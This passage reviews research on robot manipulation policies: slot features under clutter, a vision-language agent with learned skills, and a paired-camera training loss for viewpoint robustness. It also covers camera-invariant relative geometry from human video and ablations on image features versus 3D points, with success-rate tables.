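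The slots had trouble with clutter. In simulations with extra objects, the robot succeeded 39% of the time using patch features and 21% using slots from the photograph-trained model, although the slots did better with new textures and lighting. With only ten slots, an added object could share a slot with the target or the gripper. Doubling the number of slots to 20 in the robot-trained model raised the success rate with added objects to 60%, but lowered it in ordinary scenes from 76% to about 61%, perhaps because the model then split single objects into several parts.

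A general vision-language model can also operate the robot directly, without a policy trained on demonstrations. In *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), such a model chooses targets, previews each movement and corrects it using close-up views. With a library of learned skills, the system succeeded in 75.6% of LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects or changed tasks. Without the skills, it succeeded in 53% and 47% of attempts in the two LIBERO-Object tests, but only 13% and 7% in the two LIBERO-Spatial tests, where objects must be placed to within centimetres. The skills, which describe how parts should line up and how to recover from a failed grasp, raised the LIBERO-Spatial figures to 80% and 73%. The main difficulty in LIBERO-Spatial was apparently the movement rather than the choice of object.

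### Training for a moved camera

Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on pairs of pictures that show the same moment from two cameras. They masked the wrist camera so that it could not hide the effect of moving the other one. The training loss has two parts:

L = L(demonstration) + λ·|v₁ − v₀|²

The first part trains the policy to reproduce the demonstrated movement from either picture. In the second part, v₀ is the direction in which the policy shifts a set of random numbers when it receives the first picture, and v₁ is the direction in which it shifts the same numbers when it receives the second. This part is zero when v₀ and v₁ are equal.

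A policy trained with one camera succeeded in 16.8% of the LIBERO-Plus camera tests. Training on the paired pictures without the second part of the loss raised success to 79.8%, and adding the second part raised it to 87.2%. Success fell to 25.8% when the second part compared pictures of different moments, so the benefit depends on pairing pictures for which the robot should make the same movement.

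The team then used a real arm, with three cameras for training and three new camera positions for testing. The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts.

| Task | Familiar cameras, first part only | Familiar cameras, both parts | New cameras, first part only | New cameras, both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take headphones off a stand | 25 | 24 | 5 | 14 |
| Put a battery in a box | 25 | 26 | 17 | 23 |
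| Close a laptop lid | 30 | 29 | 26 | 30 |

The lid is large and its hinge guides the movement, so a small error in position probably matters little. The headphones have a thin band, and in most of the remaining failures the robot found the headphones but could not align its gripper accurately enough with the band at the end. From the highest new camera, the policy trained with only the first part of the loss failed all ten headphone attempts, while the full method succeeded in four.

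The method has limits even in simulation. When Huang and colleagues restricted the training cameras to part of the range, the second part of the loss still helped at new distances and new angles around the table, but it made the results worse when the camera was raised higher than in training.

*HumanEgo* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) solves the camera problem mainly with geometry. Its policy learns from 30 minutes of video per task, recorded by people wearing camera glasses. It receives an image and the position and rotation of each object and hand, including where each hand is relative to each object. These relative positions do not depend on the camera. If the mug is at m and the gripper at g in camera coordinates, moving the camera sideways by k changes them to m − k and g − k, but the difference g − m stays the same.

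The robot served bread and unstacked cups with one condition changed at a time. Average success over the two tasks was 91.25% under ordinary conditions and 85 to 91.25% with a new background, lighting, viewpoint, extra objects or unfamiliar versions of the objects. The relative positions only partly explain the viewpoint result. The people also moved their heads between recordings, so the training data covered many camera angles, and calibration gave the robot its camera's position. Huang and colleagues' policy had no such calibration.

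### Features, geometry or training data

Better features are the least convincing explanation for these gains. Zhang and colleagues kept GAM's frozen 3D model and changed only what the policy received from it. They trained each version on tidy scenes, then ran 200 attempts in tidy scenes and 200 in randomised ones. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Image features | 3D points | Tidy scenes | Randomised scenes |
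|---|---|---|---|
| requested objects and arm | requested objects | 51.5 | 42.0 |
| whole picture | requested objects | 30.5 | 14.0 |
| requested objects and arm | whole scene | 18.5 | 7.0 |
| whole picture | whole scene | 17.0 | 3.5 |
| requested objects and arm | none | 21.5 | 19.0 |
| none | requested objects | 19.5 | 12.5 |

Success in randomised scenes ranged from 3.5% to 42.0% across versions that used the same source of features. Selecting the right objects made the largest difference, and the policy also needed both appearance and geometry. Geometry alone does not prevent failures in randomised scenes. On the full set of 50 tasks, DP3, an earlier policy that receives the 3D points of the whole scene, fell from 55.2% success in tidy scenes to 5.0% in randomised ones. With selection, however, the policy cannot recover if the 3D model selects the wrong object, and it may hit an obstacle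 that the selection left out.

Wang and colleagues found a similarly large effect of geometry in a flower-watering task. The robot succeeded in 7.5% of trials with only the original pictures of human hands. Pictures of a robot arm, which removed the difference in appearance between training and use, raised this to 32.5%. Adding object and hand positions to the original pictures instead raised it to 85%, and the complete system reached 95%. The test took place under ordinary conditions, so it doesn't measure how much geometry protects against a new camera or background.

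In Huang and colleagues' experiment with moved cameras, training on varied views accounted for 63 of the 70 points gained, though the training cameras came from the same range as the test cameras. More stable features did not help by themselves. When the team gave the policy additional features from a 3D reconstruction model that change little with the viewpoint, success stayed at 15.3% in an exploratory run. Features from the wrong picture worked about as well, which suggests that the policy was not using their content.

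RageVLA changed both the training data and the policy's input, and Singh and Kanjilal did not train versions with only one of the changes. Removing the object list from the finished system gives a rough indication of how much each change matters. In the original layouts, success stayed at 96.5% without the list. When objects had swapped places, removing the list lowered success from 96.5% to 69%, still far above the 19.5% that π0.5 reached with its original training data. The policy may therefore have also learned from the varied data to find moved objects using its other inputs. Training π0.5 on the same rearranged demonstrations would show how much of the difference is due to the data alone.
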